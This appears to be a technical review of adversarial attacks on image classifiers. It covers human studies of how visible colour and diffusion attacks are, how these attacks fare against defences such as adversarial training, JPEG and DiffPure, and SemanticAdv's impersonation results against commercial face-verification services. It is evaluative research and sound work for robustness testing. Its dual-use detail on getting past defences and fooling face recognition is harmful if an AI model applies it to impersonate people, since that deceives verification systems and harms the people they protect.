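Fazlija and colleagues tested three colour attacks (SAE, cAdv and Natural Color Fool) and three diffusion attacks (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA). AdvPP samples images that are likely to fool the classifier and also likely under a generative model fitted to the original picture. The researchers ran each attack on the same 2,966 ImageNet photographs to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The attacks succeeded in 6,924 of 17,796 attempts (38.9%), and 346 people rated samples of the successful images.

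| Attack | Success rate | Mean, originals | Mean, altered | Gap | p, gap above −0.2 | p, gap below +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 14.2% | 0.921 | −1.063 | 1.98 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 1.000 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 0.919 | −1.674 | 2.59 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1.000 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | 1.029 | −1.687 | 2.72 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1.000 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1.000 | −1.386 | 2.39 | 3.0 × 10⁻³³ | 1.000 |
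| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.587 | −0.519 | 1.11 | 2.1 × 10⁻²³ | 1.000 |
| ACA | 42.8% | 0.715 | −1.155 | 1.87 | 1.7 × 10⁻²⁷ | 1.000 |

All six attacks failed. To pass, an attack needed a value below 0.05 in the last column. The tiny p-values in the sixth column show only that the altered images did not look more real than the originals by 0.2 or more.

The p-values here are so close to 1 that the opposite one-sided test would strongly support a gap larger than 0.2. Even AdvPP's gap is more than five times the bound. Failing an equivalence test does not by itself prove that two sets of images look different, as study A illustrates.

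Ranking attacks only by how people rate the altered images can be misleading. SAE's altered images scored higher than ACA's, but the gap between original and altered images is smaller for ACA because its viewers also trusted the originals less. People spent more than eight seconds per image on average in the AdvPP and ACA experiments, compared with six to seven in the others. They seem to have found these images harder to judge, which made them doubt real photographs too.

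Natural Color Fool often tinted the whole picture strongly, while cAdv added distinct patches of colour. DiffAttack produced unnaturally smooth textures and damaged written text. ACA's outputs were practically new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals. SCOOTER didn't ask participants what the pictures showed, so its results can't establish whether ACA preserved the original labels. Some of ACA's successes may be images that people, like the model, would label differently from the originals.

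A seventh experiment tested GA-DMI-FSA, an unrestricted attack built for transfer. It generates images using several surrogate models and stops at the smallest change that fools a separate group of models. Only 108 of its 2,966 images (3.6%) fooled the ResNet-50. Fifty people gave them an average score of −0.518, against 0.487 for the originals, so this attack failed as well.

### GPT-4o and automatic metrics as substitutes

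A SCOOTER study costs about £215 ($293) per attack, mostly in payments to participants. Fazlija and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, the same rating scale as the participants and similar instructions. Each image cost about $0.0017, so rating 2,966 adversarial images would cost about $4.90. Rating the originals would cost the same, but they would need to be rated only once for all attacks.

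| Images | People's mean rating | GPT-4o's mean rating | Share GPT-4o classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.87 | 1.81 | 95.8% |
| SAE | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | −1.50 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | +0.50 | 29.5% |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61.4% |

GPT-4o was useful for rejecting obvious failures, but it was least reliable on the attacks that people also found hardest. It rated the average AdvPP image as more likely real than modified, while people rated it as more likely modified. A poor rating from GPT-4o is a good reason to improve an attack before paying for a human study, but a good rating cannot replace the study. A newer model may match people's ratings better or worse than GPT-4o does, so anyone who uses one should first test it on SCOOTER's published ratings.

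The automatic metrics did worse. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight of them into one ranking, which placed Natural Color Fool first and AdvPP and ACA last. The human ratings placed AdvPP first and Natural Color Fool last.

Differences in the number of images may explain part of this reversal. The Fréchet distance tends to be too high for small sets of images. It uses the same formula as FID, but here the features came from a different network. AdvPP had only 241 successful images and a distance of 1,865, while Natural Color Fool had more than 2,700 images and a distance of 147. SAE had the second-fewest images and the second-highest distance. A fair comparison would use the same number of images for every attack, and preferably edits of the same photographs.

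Metrics that compare each altered image with its original avoid this problem, but they did not correlate well with people's ratings either. TOPIQ, a learned measure of image quality, was the most consistent of 15 such metrics. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.46 for SAE, 0.27 for DiffAttack and between −0.06 and 0.14 for the other four attacks.

Noise in the human ratings probably lowers some of these correlations. The Natural Color Fool images averaged fewer than two ratings each, too few to measure how people see an individual picture. A lack of ratings doesn't explain AdvPP's correlation of only 0.10 with TOPIQ, since its images averaged about ten ratings each.

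*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), an earlier study, reports a more favourable result for LPIPS, which correlated well with how often people called an attacked image different from its original. However, the study compared whole attacks at various strengths, and predicting that a strong attack is more visible than a weak one is easier than ranking individual images from the same attack. LPIPS may therefore be good enough for setting an attack's strength but not for certifying that an image looks unchanged.

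### One victim and only the successful images

The choice of victim network probably made the changes more visible. An adversarially trained network resists small perturbations, so an attack may have to change the picture more to fool it. The network also classified the chosen photographs correctly with high confidence before the attack. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) describes the same effect for pixel-wise attacks, which produce visible artefacts when they have to fool robust networks reliably.

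This may be one reason cAdv did so much better in its own user study. It also matters that those workers had three seconds per pair, whereas SCOOTER's participants had no time limit and knew that a leaderboard would rank them by accuracy. SCOOTER's results therefore describe attentive viewers looking for alterations, and a casual viewer would probably notice fewer.

Fazlija and colleagues argue that their findings are not specific to this victim model. They tested the adversarial images on four ordinary classifiers and found almost no correlation between an image's rating and the number of classifiers it fooled, with rank correlations between −0.16 and 0.08 for the six attacks. But every image in this test had been made to fool the robust ResNet-50. The result therefore shows only that images with more visible changes did not transfer much better than the others. Measuring how visible the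 changes would be if an attack had to fool only an ordinary network would require new images and new ratings.

Leaving out failed attempts also affects the comparison. AdvPP's ratings cover the 8.1% of photographs on which it succeeded, and Natural Color Fool's cover 92.2%. If AdvPP succeeded mainly on photographs that needed only a small change, its rating would look better than it would on typical photographs. Comparing attacks only on photographs where all of them succeeded would address this, but including AdvPP would leave few photographs to compare.

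Another option is to report a joint success rate, the share of all source photographs for which the attack fooled the model and viewers still rated the result as real. Failed attempts would count against the attack, so AdvPP could score at most 8.1% despite its advantage in appearance.

### Adding a pixel-wise baseline

None of the seven attacks in SCOOTER is norm-bounded, so its results can't show whether people notice semantic edits more or less than pixel noise with the same success rate. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* tested both kinds of attack with one protocol. It measured how often people called an attacked image different from its original, using L-infinity noise, L2 noise, changes to JPEG data, spatial warping and recolouring. It then compared this with each attack's success on a classifier trained to resist that attack. Of the five, L2 noise was the strongest relative to its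 visibility, ahead of warping and recolouring. This is only one set of attacks, but it shows that semantic attacks don't always have an advantage over pixel noise.

Adding a baseline to SCOOTER would need few changes, since its instructions already tell participants to count visible noise as a modification. A suitable design would work as follows:

- **Attack the same photographs and victim.** The six main attacks had white-box access to the victim, so PGD with restarts is a fair counterpart. Budgets of 4, 8, 16 and 32 levels would cover a wide range of success rates and visibility.
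- **Put both attacks in one session.** The average rating of the originals varied from 0.49 to 1.03 across the seven experiments, so a comparison between separate groups of viewers is unreliable. Each person could rate 40 originals, 30 semantic edits and 30 pixel-wise images, without seeing two versions of the same photograph.
- **Match the image format.** DiffAttack worked at 224 × 224 pixels and AdvPP at 256 × 256, while most of the source photographs kept their original dimensions. Viewers should see originals and both kinds of adversarial image at the same size and with the same file compression, or they may respond to blur or cropping.
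- **Ask about the label separately.** A different group should name the main object, choosing from the original label, the victim's wrong answer, a few similar classes and "none of these". They should label some originals too, because people also make mistakes on unaltered photographs.
- **Test the claim directly.** To claim that a semantic attack looks more natural than PGD, the researcher should test the difference between their ratings at matched success rates. To claim that its changes are imperceptible, the researcher needs the equivalence test against the originals.

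Testing four PGD budgets would cost roughly £860, at about £215 per group of 50. A researcher with less money could use automatic metrics to narrow the range, then test only the budget whose success rate is closest to the semantic attack's. Suppose PGD at 16 levels matched Natural Color Fool's 92.2% success rate. If PGD's rating gap were 1.8, Natural Color Fool's gap of 2.7 would mean that its colours were easier to notice than PGD's noise. If PGD's gap were 2.9, the recolouring would be slightly harder to notice, though people would still notice both.

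## Comparing attacks on defended models

An attack's success rate on a defended model depends partly on whether the defence is designed to stop that kind of attack. Most published defences target small pixel changes, which puts a pixel-wise baseline at a disadvantage compared with a semantic attack.

### The changes that each defence targets

Adversarial training has two alternating parts. For each training image, an attack searches a permitted set of changes, Δ, for the one that raises the loss most. The network's weights θ then move to lower that loss:

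min over θ of the average of [max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y)]

Usually Δ contains every pixel change up to some ε in the L-infinity norm. Training includes no changes outside Δ, such as a hue shift or pixel noise larger than ε.

Input filters alter the picture before it is classified, without changing the network. JPEG compression splits the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones less precisely. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels. Both remove fine detail, which is where most pixel-wise noise lies. If an attack raises and lowers alternate pixels by 16 levels in a chessboard pattern, averaging over 2 × 2 blocks cancels the change, but it does not reduce a uniform shift of 16 levels.

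DiffPure is a purification method that adds random noise to the picture to hide the attacker's pattern, then uses a diffusion model to remove noise step by step until the picture looks natural. The noise hides fine changes much better than broad ones. Suppose it has a standard deviation of 50 levels, which easily hides a 16-level change to one pixel. Averaged over a region of 32 × 32 pixels, the noise has a standard deviation of only about 50/32, or 1.6 levels. A uniform 16-level shift of the region is ten times larger, so the diffusion model will probably keep it as part of the picture.

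### ColorFool against pixel-wise attacks

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues tested ColorFool on three versions of a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10. One was trained normally, one with PCL, and one with both PCL and adversarial training. PCL is a loss that restricts where each class's features may lie inside the network. The baselines included BIM (their name for I-FGSM), TI-BIM, which smooths the gradient at each step, and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest L2 change.

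| Attack | Ordinary training | PCL | PCL and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 96.9% | 56.0% | 50.0% |
| TI-BIM | 96.3% | 61.9% | 57.7% |
| DeepFool | 85.5% | 78.4% | 66.5% |
| SAE | 86.7% | 89.6% | 96.6% |
| ColorFool | 99.4% | 100% | 99.9% |

ColorFool's lead over the BIM baseline was 2.5 points on the ordinary network and 49.9 points on the most heavily defended one. ColorFool's success rate barely changed, so nearly all of the growth in its lead came from the fall in BIM's. The adversarial training had used images made with BIM. The wider lead therefore shows a gap in the defence's coverage without establishing that ColorFool is the stronger attack. SAE's success rate rose by ten points, so these defences may have made the network easier to fool with colour changes.

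Attackers can choose any family of attack and would look for a gap in a defence's coverage, so a successful semantic attack is good evidence that the defence is weak. If ColorFool fools the network on 99.9% of the images, at most 0.1% can withstand an attacker who is free to use it, however badly BIM does. This evidence is weaker where recolouring would reveal the attack, for example if someone compares the picture with a known object. Pixel-wise attackers are also free to exceed the ε used in training, so a paper that says only semantic attacks get past a defence should also try pixel-wise attacks at larger budgets and in other norms.

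In another test, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues filtered the adversarial images by reducing the number of brightness levels, applying a median filter or compressing them as JPEGs. They reported each attack's success rate after the filter that worked best against it. The colour attacks still succeeded more than 60% of the time on every dataset and classifier. In contrast, filtering restored the original prediction for around 70% of the images from DeepFool and SparseFool, which changes few pixels.

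These baselines were easy to filter out. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, and the BIM in this study stopped at its first success, so a slight disturbance could undo either attack. Zhao and colleagues later ran PGD with a full budget of 16/255 on a ResNet-50. In the earlier version of their study, PGD still succeeded on 98% to 100% of the images after each of three filters, including one that reduced the number of brightness levels and one that randomly resized and padded the image. They point out that such filters had worked against much smaller perturbations. ColorFool's advantage over these baselines under filtering therefore doesn't hold against pixel-wise attacks in general.

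Filters can also detect attacks. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues flagged an image if filtering changed the classifier's output by more than a threshold, set to flag 5% of clean images. On scene photographs classified by a ResNet-50, 75% of ColorFool's images escaped detection, compared with 5% of BIM's and 19% of TI-BIM's. This test has the same weakness, since a full-budget perturbation that survives filtering would also be harder to detect this way.

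### Natural Color Fool and a filter that removes colour

Yuan and colleagues tested Natural Color Fool on 11 defences, using Inception v3 as the surrogate. Its success rate averaged 48.1%, compared with 22.8% to 38.1% for five other colour attacks. The defended models misclassified an average of 16.3% of the unaltered photographs. As in the tests on undefended models, there was no pixel-wise baseline.

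Four of the defences altered the picture before passing it to a VGG-19. NRP is a network trained to remove adversarial perturbations, and ComDefend is a learned form of image compression. The last column below gives the estimated share of correctly classified photographs that the classifier got wrong after the attack, assuming that photographs it already got wrong stayed wrong.

| Defence before VGG-19 | Clean error | Error after Natural Color Fool | Estimated success on correctly classified images |
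|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 57.7% | 52% |
| JPEG | 17.4% | 62.6% | 55% |
| NRP | 16.8% | 66.2% | 59% |
| ComDefend | 28.2% | 73.5% | 63% |
| Conversion to greyscale | 26.7% | 37.9% | 15% |

Yuan and colleagues observed that JPEG, NRP and ComDefend seemed to help the attack instead of stopping it. They suggest that the filters preserved the colours but damaged details the classifier needed, such as a bird's feathers. The estimates support this, though much of the increase in raw success comes from errors that the filters also cause on unaltered photographs.

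Greyscale conversion was the only one of the four defences that targeted colour, and it cut the recolouring attack's estimated success rate from 52% to 15%. The attack still sometimes worked, probably because recolouring also changes brightness. Greyscale conversion is an impractical defence because it more than doubled the error on clean photographs. But the result shows how strongly the ranking of attacks could depend on the choice of filter, since pixel noise survives greyscale conversion as changes in brightness.

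### Smooth perturbations and DiffPure

Pixel-wise attacks also differ in which defences they get past. Zhao and colleagues made adversarial images on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and tested them on nine defences. The table gives error rates for three of the defences, again from the earlier version of their study. RFA uses an adversarially trained surrogate, and CDA uses a trained generator.

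| Images | DiffPure | NRP | Adversarial training (L-infinity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 8.3% | 9.8% | 22.2% |
| PGD | 13.1% | 78.9% | 22.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 21.4% | 49.4% | 22.6% |
| DI-FGSM | 16.1% | 81.4% | 22.9% |
| CDA | 62.0% | 3.9% | 26.0% |
| RFA | 69.4% | 21.0% | 62.0% |

DiffPure stopped most PGD images but few CDA or RFA images. Zhao and colleagues found this surprising given DiffPure's claimed state-of-the-art robustness, even against white-box attacks. They suggest that its random noise cannot remove smooth perturbations or ones that follow the shapes in the picture. NRP had nearly the opposite weakness, which they attribute to its training on smooth perturbations. The classifier defended by NRP even did better on CDA images than on unaltered photographs.

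CDA and RFA get past DiffPure while staying within a pixel limit, so a change doesn't have to be semantic to get past this defence. If a colour attack beats PGD on DiffPure, it may do so only because its changes are smooth. The comparison lacks a smooth pixel-wise attack as a baseline.

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues provides several candidate baselines. They used the same surrogate type and budget as Zhao and colleagues, and tested the images on five defences. These include HGD, a trained denoiser, and RS (randomised smoothing), which classifies noisy copies of the image and takes a vote. The TIM attack is MI-FGSM with a smoothed gradient.

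| Attack | Adversarial training | HGD | RS | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6% | 17.9% | 27.4% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| TIM | 41.7% | 25.4% | 32.5% | 56.6% | 32.3% |
| MEF | 47.6% | 86.7% | 41.2% | 81.6% | 44.3% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 98.1% | 69.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% |

MI-FGSM and TIM both had a 57.9% success rate on an undefended VGG-16, but TIM's was 19 points higher than MI-FGSM's against DiffPure, which fits Zhao and colleagues' explanation. OPS reached 88.9% against DiffPure, possibly because it builds perturbations that still work after random changes to the image. A semantic attack with a 50% success rate against DiffPure would be 41 points above I-FGSM and 39 points below OPS.

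### How much of the 40% is clean error

I-FGSM and MI-FGSM seem fairly effective against adversarial training in this table, with success rates of about 40%. These rates include errors the model makes without an attack, because Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer as a success. Readers can't calculate the exact share of these errors from the results tables, which have no row for unaltered photographs.

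The results suggest that clean errors account for nearly all of the 40%. Of the 27 gradient-based attacks in the benchmark, 14 scored between 39.7% and 41.2% on the adversarially trained model, although their scores on VGG-16 ranged from 36.5% to 72.6%. If these attacks were causing many of the errors on the defended model, the stronger ones would probably cause noticeably more.

Zhao and colleagues tested a similar case in which the clean error is known. Their adversarially trained model misclassified 22.2% of the unaltered photographs and 22.1% of the PGD images, so PGD did not increase the error. Their model and photographs were different, so this doesn't settle whether the same is true of Wang and colleagues' model. Noise of 16/255 could also cause a general loss of accuracy of a few percentage points in a network trained on smaller changes.

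If the clean error in Wang and colleagues' test were 39%, I-FGSM would have added 0.7 percentage points to the error rate, MI-FGSM 1.6 and OPS 21.9. These are about 1%, 3% and 36% of the images the model classified correctly before the attack. OPS would then be more than ten times as successful as MI-FGSM, although its published rate is only 1.5 times as high. A semantic attack's score of 45% on this model would be just as hard to interpret. Testing all the attacks on the same set of images, each classified correctly before the attack, avoids this problem.

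### Black-box attacks on strong defences

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) used another way to avoid counting clean errors. They treated an attack as successful only if it changed the model's prediction. They ran 14 norm-bounded black-box attacks on nine defended ImageNet models, with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

The transfer attacks almost always failed. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, MI-FGSM succeeded on 1.7% of the images, and LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks in the study, succeeded on 2.9%. Square Attack, which queries the victim, reached 16.1%, and the white-box AutoAttack reached 43.8%. On Swin-L, a large transformer with one of the strongest defences at the time, the rates were 0.6%, 1.0%, 8.7% and 26.0%, in the same order. The AutoAttack results show that many adversarial images exist within the budget, but the transfer attacks seldom find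 them.

Standard attacks score low on defended models partly because they usually use ordinary surrogates. When Djilani and colleagues replaced these with adversarially trained surrogates, success on defended models rose by about six points on average. The success rate of BASES, which adjusts a group of surrogates using feedback from the victim model, rose from 1.3% to 12.6% on Swin-L. Against an undefended ResNet-50, the same change lowered success by an average of 35 points. A semantic attack that scores 10% on Swin-L would therefore look very strong next to MI-FGSM with an ordinary surrogate, but not next to BASES with adversarially trained ones. Both the semantic attack and the baseline should be able to use adversarially trained surrogates.

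Djilani and colleagues also tested a defence that combines a robust network with an ordinary one. It ranked second of the nine against AutoAttack, but several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled models with plain adversarial training, probably because the attackers' surrogates resembled its ordinary network. Robustness against one pixel-wise attack therefore predicts robustness only imperfectly, even against other pixel-wise attacks.

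The low transfer between robust models at 4/255 in the 2026 study by Wang, Zheng and colleagues is consistent with this. But their robust Swin-B was a very good surrogate for attacking ordinary classifiers at 16/255, so a robust surrogate isn't always a handicap against undefended models. The budget and the architecture probably both matter.

### Training on semantic changes

The reverse test is to train the defence on semantic changes. Tsai, Hsiung and colleagues (2021) did this in *Generalizing Adversarial Training to Composite Semantic Perturbations* with generalized adversarial training (GAT), which trains a network on combinations of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation changes together with L-infinity noise. In their tests on CIFAR-10, hue could take any value, rotation could reach 10 degrees either way, and saturation and contrast could vary by 30%.

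The semantic attack uses gradients to adjust each setting in turn, for example shifting the hue in the direction that raises the loss. It can combine all five changes and search for the most damaging order to apply them in. The success rates below cover only images that each network classified correctly before the attack. TRADES is a form of adversarial training on pixel noise, and the GAT network here started from the TRADES network.

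| Network | Pixel noise, 8/255 | Hue only | Five semantic changes, best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 19.0% | 63.6% |
| TRADES | 14.5% | 21.2% | 86.4% |
| GAT | 19.2% | 1.9% | 24.4% |

Against the combined semantic attack, the network trained on pixel noise did worse than the undefended one. GAT reduced the attack's success from 86.4% to 24.4%, but pixel noise's success rose by about five percentage points. The semantic attack's large advantage over pixel noise on the TRADES network therefore depended heavily on what that network had trained on.

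The remaining five-point lead on the GAT network is weak evidence that the semantic attack is stronger, because the pixel-wise attack took only five steps, while the combined attack could take up to 125 (five steps for each of five changes, with the sequence repeated up to five times). The five-step pixel-wise attack was probably too weak. Tsai and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 trained with Mądry and colleagues' method kept 73.7% accuracy under it. Bartoldson and colleagues' best 2024 classifier had the same accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget, and a standard network from 2021 is unlikely to have been as robust.

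GAT trains on pixel noise as well as semantic changes, so the experiment doesn't show how well a pixel-wise attack works against a purely semantic defence. Even with this training, the attack success rate on the GAT network rose from 24.4% to 46.2% when Tsai and colleagues added L-infinity noise to the five semantic changes.

### A two-by-two comparison

Testing both standard and semantic attacks against a defence built for each shows the coverage problem. The success rates in this example are invented, and the undefended network serves as a reference.

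| Attack | No defence | Network trained on pixel noise | Network trained on recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99% | 35% | 97% |
| Colour attack | 90% | 85% | 30% |

Against the network trained on pixel noise, the colour attack succeeds on 85% of the images and PGD on 35%. A paper that tested only this network would report a 50-point lead for the colour attack, although the network's defence was built for PGD. Against the defence built for the colour attack, PGD succeeds on 97% and the colour attack on 30%. PGD therefore has the higher success rate both when each attack is tested against its own defence and when each is tested against the other's, so the full table gives no reason to call the colour attack stronger.

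The case for the colour attack would be stronger if it also succeeded more often than the standard attack when each faced a network trained to resist it. For that comparison to be informative, the two defences need to be about equally thorough. Both networks should have the same architecture and training images, and each should train on the full range of changes that its attack may use. If the colour defence was trained only on mild recolouring, the colour attack will look too strong. Each attack should generate new adversarial images for every network, and the attacks should be matched on access to the network, computation, visible change and test images.

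The comparison can also use filters as defences, which need no training. The researcher puts JPEG compression before a classifier to weaken pixel noise, and greyscale conversion before the same classifier to weaken recolouring. Yuan and colleagues' results already provide estimated success rates for the colour attack of 55% under JPEG and 15% under greyscale. Running OPS or TIM on the same photographs would provide the corresponding rates for pixel noise. If the attacker knows about the filter, both attacks should calculate their gradients through it.

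In either version, the table should include the share of images that each defended model still classifies correctly under both attacks, since an attacker who can use either kind of attack needs only one to succeed. In the invented example, the network trained on pixel noise could withstand both attacks on at most 15% of the images, and the network trained on recolouring on at most 3%.

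## Four published comparisons re-examined

Four comparisons of semantic and pixel-wise attacks, published between 2019 and 2026, show how much an attack's reported advantage can depend on the baseline, the threshold or the measure. Two of them test the same attack, DiffAttack, and seem to contradict each other.

### How SemanticAdv impersonates someone

A face-verification system decides whether two photographs show the same person. A network converts each face into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the system accepts the pair if the distance between the embeddings is below a threshold. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of pairs showing different people that the system accepts. For the ResNet-101 that Qiu and colleagues used as their main surrogate, a threshold of 1.24 gives an FPR of 0.001, and a stricter threshold of 0.60 gives 0.0001.

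SemanticAdv tries to make a photograph of one person pass as another, so it is a targeted attack. It uses StarGAN, an image generator whose encoder turns a portrait and a list of attributes into a feature map, and whose decoder turns the feature map back into a portrait. The attack encodes the portrait once with its real attributes, giving F, and once with one attribute changed, giving F_new. It then blends the two:

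F* = β × F + (1 − β) × F_new

β contains a separate number between 0 and 1 for every value in the feature map. An optimiser adjusts these numbers to bring the decoded portrait's embedding closer to the target person's, while a smoothness penalty discourages neighbouring numbers from differing much. The attack has nothing more to gain once the distance drops below a threshold that the attacker chooses.

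Two of the paper's experiments help explain why this works. In one, Qiu and colleagues replaced β with a single number that moves the attribute itself from its old value to its new one, for example from black hair to blonde. At an FPR of 0.001, this fooled the ResNet-101 0.08% of the time, compared with 100% for the feature-map blend. In the other, they tested edits with no adversarial optimisation, which succeeded on at most 0.31% of faces, even though a face counted as a success if any of its 17 edits worked.

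Changing someone's hair colour therefore almost never makes the network mistake them for the target. SemanticAdv succeeds because β lets it make many small adjustments, as a pixel-wise attack does, but within the range of a plausible edit. This makes it important to compare SemanticAdv with a pixel-wise attack that starts from an edited portrait.

### Results on commercial services

Qiu and colleagues generated adversarial images using the ResNet-101 and sent them to three commercial services, Face++, AliYun and Microsoft Azure, without using the services' outputs to improve the images. CW is the Carlini-Wagner attack, and StarGAN+CW edits the portrait and then runs CW on the result. M-DI²-FGSM combines momentum with random resizing. Azure publishes no thresholds for particular false-positive rates, so a pair counts as a match there if the reported likelihood is at least 0.5.

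| Service and threshold | Original photographs | Attribute edit only | CW | StarGAN+CW | MI-FGSM | M-DI²-FGSM | SemanticAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++, FPR 0.001 | 2.04% | 4.21% | 37.24% | 47.45% | 53.89% | 56.12% | 67.69% |
| Face++, FPR 0.0001 | 0.51% | 0.53% | 20.41% | 26.02% | 30.57% | 33.67% | 48.21% |
| AliYun, FPR 0.001 | 0.50% | 0.50% | 18.00% | 20.00% | 29.50% | 30.00% | 36.50% |
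| AliYun, FPR 0.0001 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.50% | 8.50% | 17.50% | 18.00% | 19.50% |
| Azure | 0.00% | 0.00% | 3.09% | 5.56% | 10.82% | 12.04% | 15.63% |

On Face++ at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.001, SemanticAdv leads CW by 30 points but M-DI²-FGSM by only 12. On AliYun at an FPR of 0.0001, it leads CW by 10 points and M-DI²-FGSM by 1.5. The leads over M-DI²-FGSM are more informative because CW transfers poorly.

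The samples were also small. Every AliYun result is a multiple of 0.5%, which suggests 200 faces, so the 1.5-point lead would be three faces. The Face++ percentages fit samples of 190 to 196 faces. The margins of error below treat the two attacks' results as separate samples.

| Service and threshold | SemanticAdv's lead over M-DI²-FGSM, with 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Face++, FPR 0.001 | 11.6 ± 9.6 points |
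| Face++, FPR 0.0001 | 14.5 ± 9.6 points |
| AliYun, FPR 0.001 | 6.5 ± 9.2 points |
| AliYun, FPR 0.0001 | 1.5 ± 7.6 points |
| Azure | 3.6 ± 6.9 points |

Only the Face++ leads are larger than their margins of error. A paired test might give narrower margins, but it would need the results for each face.

The baseline settings could have biased the comparison in either direction. MI-FGSM and M-DI²-FGSM had a budget of 8 brightness levels, half the usual 16, and would probably have done better with a larger one. But Qiu and colleagues used the ensemble version of MI-FGSM, which attacks several surrogates at once, and this may have given it an advantage over SemanticAdv.

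The comparison also omits a combination of StarGAN with M-DI²-FGSM. On Face++ at an FPR of 0.001, editing the portrait first raised CW's success rate by 10.2 points. If it did the same for M-DI²-FGSM, the combined baseline would reach 66.3%, close to SemanticAdv's 67.7%. At an FPR of 0.0001, the edit added only 5.6 points to CW, and a similar gain for M-DI²-FGSM would leave SemanticAdv about nine points ahead. The gain could differ for M-DI²-FGSM, so finding out how much SemanticAdv's optimised blend contributes would require running the experiment.

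How far each attack pushed the embedding towards the target mattered even more than the choice of attack. These are the success rates on Face++ at an FPR of 0.001 for images made with three different stopping thresholds:

| Stopping threshold on the surrogate | CW | StarGAN+CW | SemanticAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 (FPR 0.001) | 9.2% | 15.9% | 20.0% |
| 0.60 (FPR 0.0001) | 28.6% | 35.4% | 58.3% |
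| 0.30 (FPR below 0.0001) | 37.2% | 47.5% | 67.7% |

Moving from the loosest stopping threshold to the strictest raised SemanticAdv's success rate by 48 points, more than its lead over any baseline. MI-FGSM and M-DI²-FGSM have no such threshold and run for a fixed number of steps, which is probably one reason they beat CW.

### Seventeen attempts against one

For each pair of faces, SemanticAdv produces 17 images, one per attribute, while CW produces one. Qiu and colleagues say they count a success if any of the 17 works, and they label this measure "Best" in their white-box results and in the test of plain edits. They do not say whether they also used it for the commercial services, the transfer tests or the experiment with adversarial training.

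The AliYun percentages are all exact multiples of 0.5%, which would be unlikely if they were averages over all 17 images of each of the 200 faces. The results therefore probably count each face once. The researchers may have sent one edit per face, or they may have sent all 17 and counted any success. In the second case, the baselines should also have had 17 varied attempts per face, since extra attempts alone can raise a success rate considerably.

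SemanticAdv's white-box success rate depends heavily on the counting rule. If a face counts as a success when any of its 17 edits succeeds, SemanticAdv matches CW at 100% on all four networks in the study. But on the ResNet-101 at an FPR of 0.0001, a single edit succeeded 76.6% of the time on average, and all 17 edits succeeded on only 19.8% of faces. CW reached 100% with one image per face, so it was the more reliable attack on a known model.

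At the stricter threshold, opening the mouth slightly or arching the eyebrows succeeded less than half the time, while making the skin paler succeeded much more often. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the networks are more robust to changes in local shape than to changes in colour. But making the skin paler changes the whole face, while opening the mouth changes a small part of it, so the size of the edited area could also explain the difference.

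### Transfer between face-recognition networks

Qiu and colleagues measured transfer between four networks, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101 each trained with two loss functions. They included only images that had already fooled the surrogate, so the diagonal of the transfer matrix is 100% by construction. When the images were made and tested at a false positive rate of 0.001, the success rate in the other twelve cells averaged 9.9% for SemanticAdv and 3.1% for CW.

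The next table gives the average success on the other three networks for images made on the main ResNet-101 surrogate.

| FPR when making the images | FPR when testing them | SemanticAdv | StarGAN+CW | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 18.2% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 86.2% | 62.7% | 57.5% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.2% | not reported | not reported |

The last two rows use images made with the same stopping threshold, so the drop in SemanticAdv's transfer rate from 86.2% to 0.2% comes entirely from the tighter test threshold. The attack had moved the images just close enough to the target on the surrogate, and on the other networks they were close enough to pass only at the looser test threshold. SemanticAdv beats both baselines in the first two rows, but the 86.2% applies to a victim whose threshold is looser than the one the attacker used on the surrogate.

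Counting only images that fooled the surrogate makes little difference in the first row, where almost every edit did so. It could matter in the second row, where edits fooled the surrogate only 76.6% of the time on average at the stricter threshold. If the matrix counts individual images, SemanticAdv's success rate over all attempts could be from 66% to 89%, depending on how many of the excluded images would also have fooled the other networks. CW's rate would stay the same because all its images fooled the surrogate. SemanticAdv would still be ahead of CW, but possibly by only 9 points instead of 29.

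### Viewers and adversarial training

In a user study, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers saw an original portrait and an attacked version for two seconds, then chose the more reasonable-looking one. They chose SemanticAdv's image over the original 39.14% of the time and CW's 30.27%. Qiu and colleagues describe 39.14% as close to the 50% expected from random guessing, which seems generous for a gap of about 11 points.

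These images came from the strictest stopping threshold, at which SemanticAdv fooled Face++ 67.7% of the time. With the loosest threshold, workers chose SemanticAdv's image 45.42% of the time, but the attack fooled Face++ only 20.0% of the time. SemanticAdv's images therefore looked best and transferred best at different thresholds.

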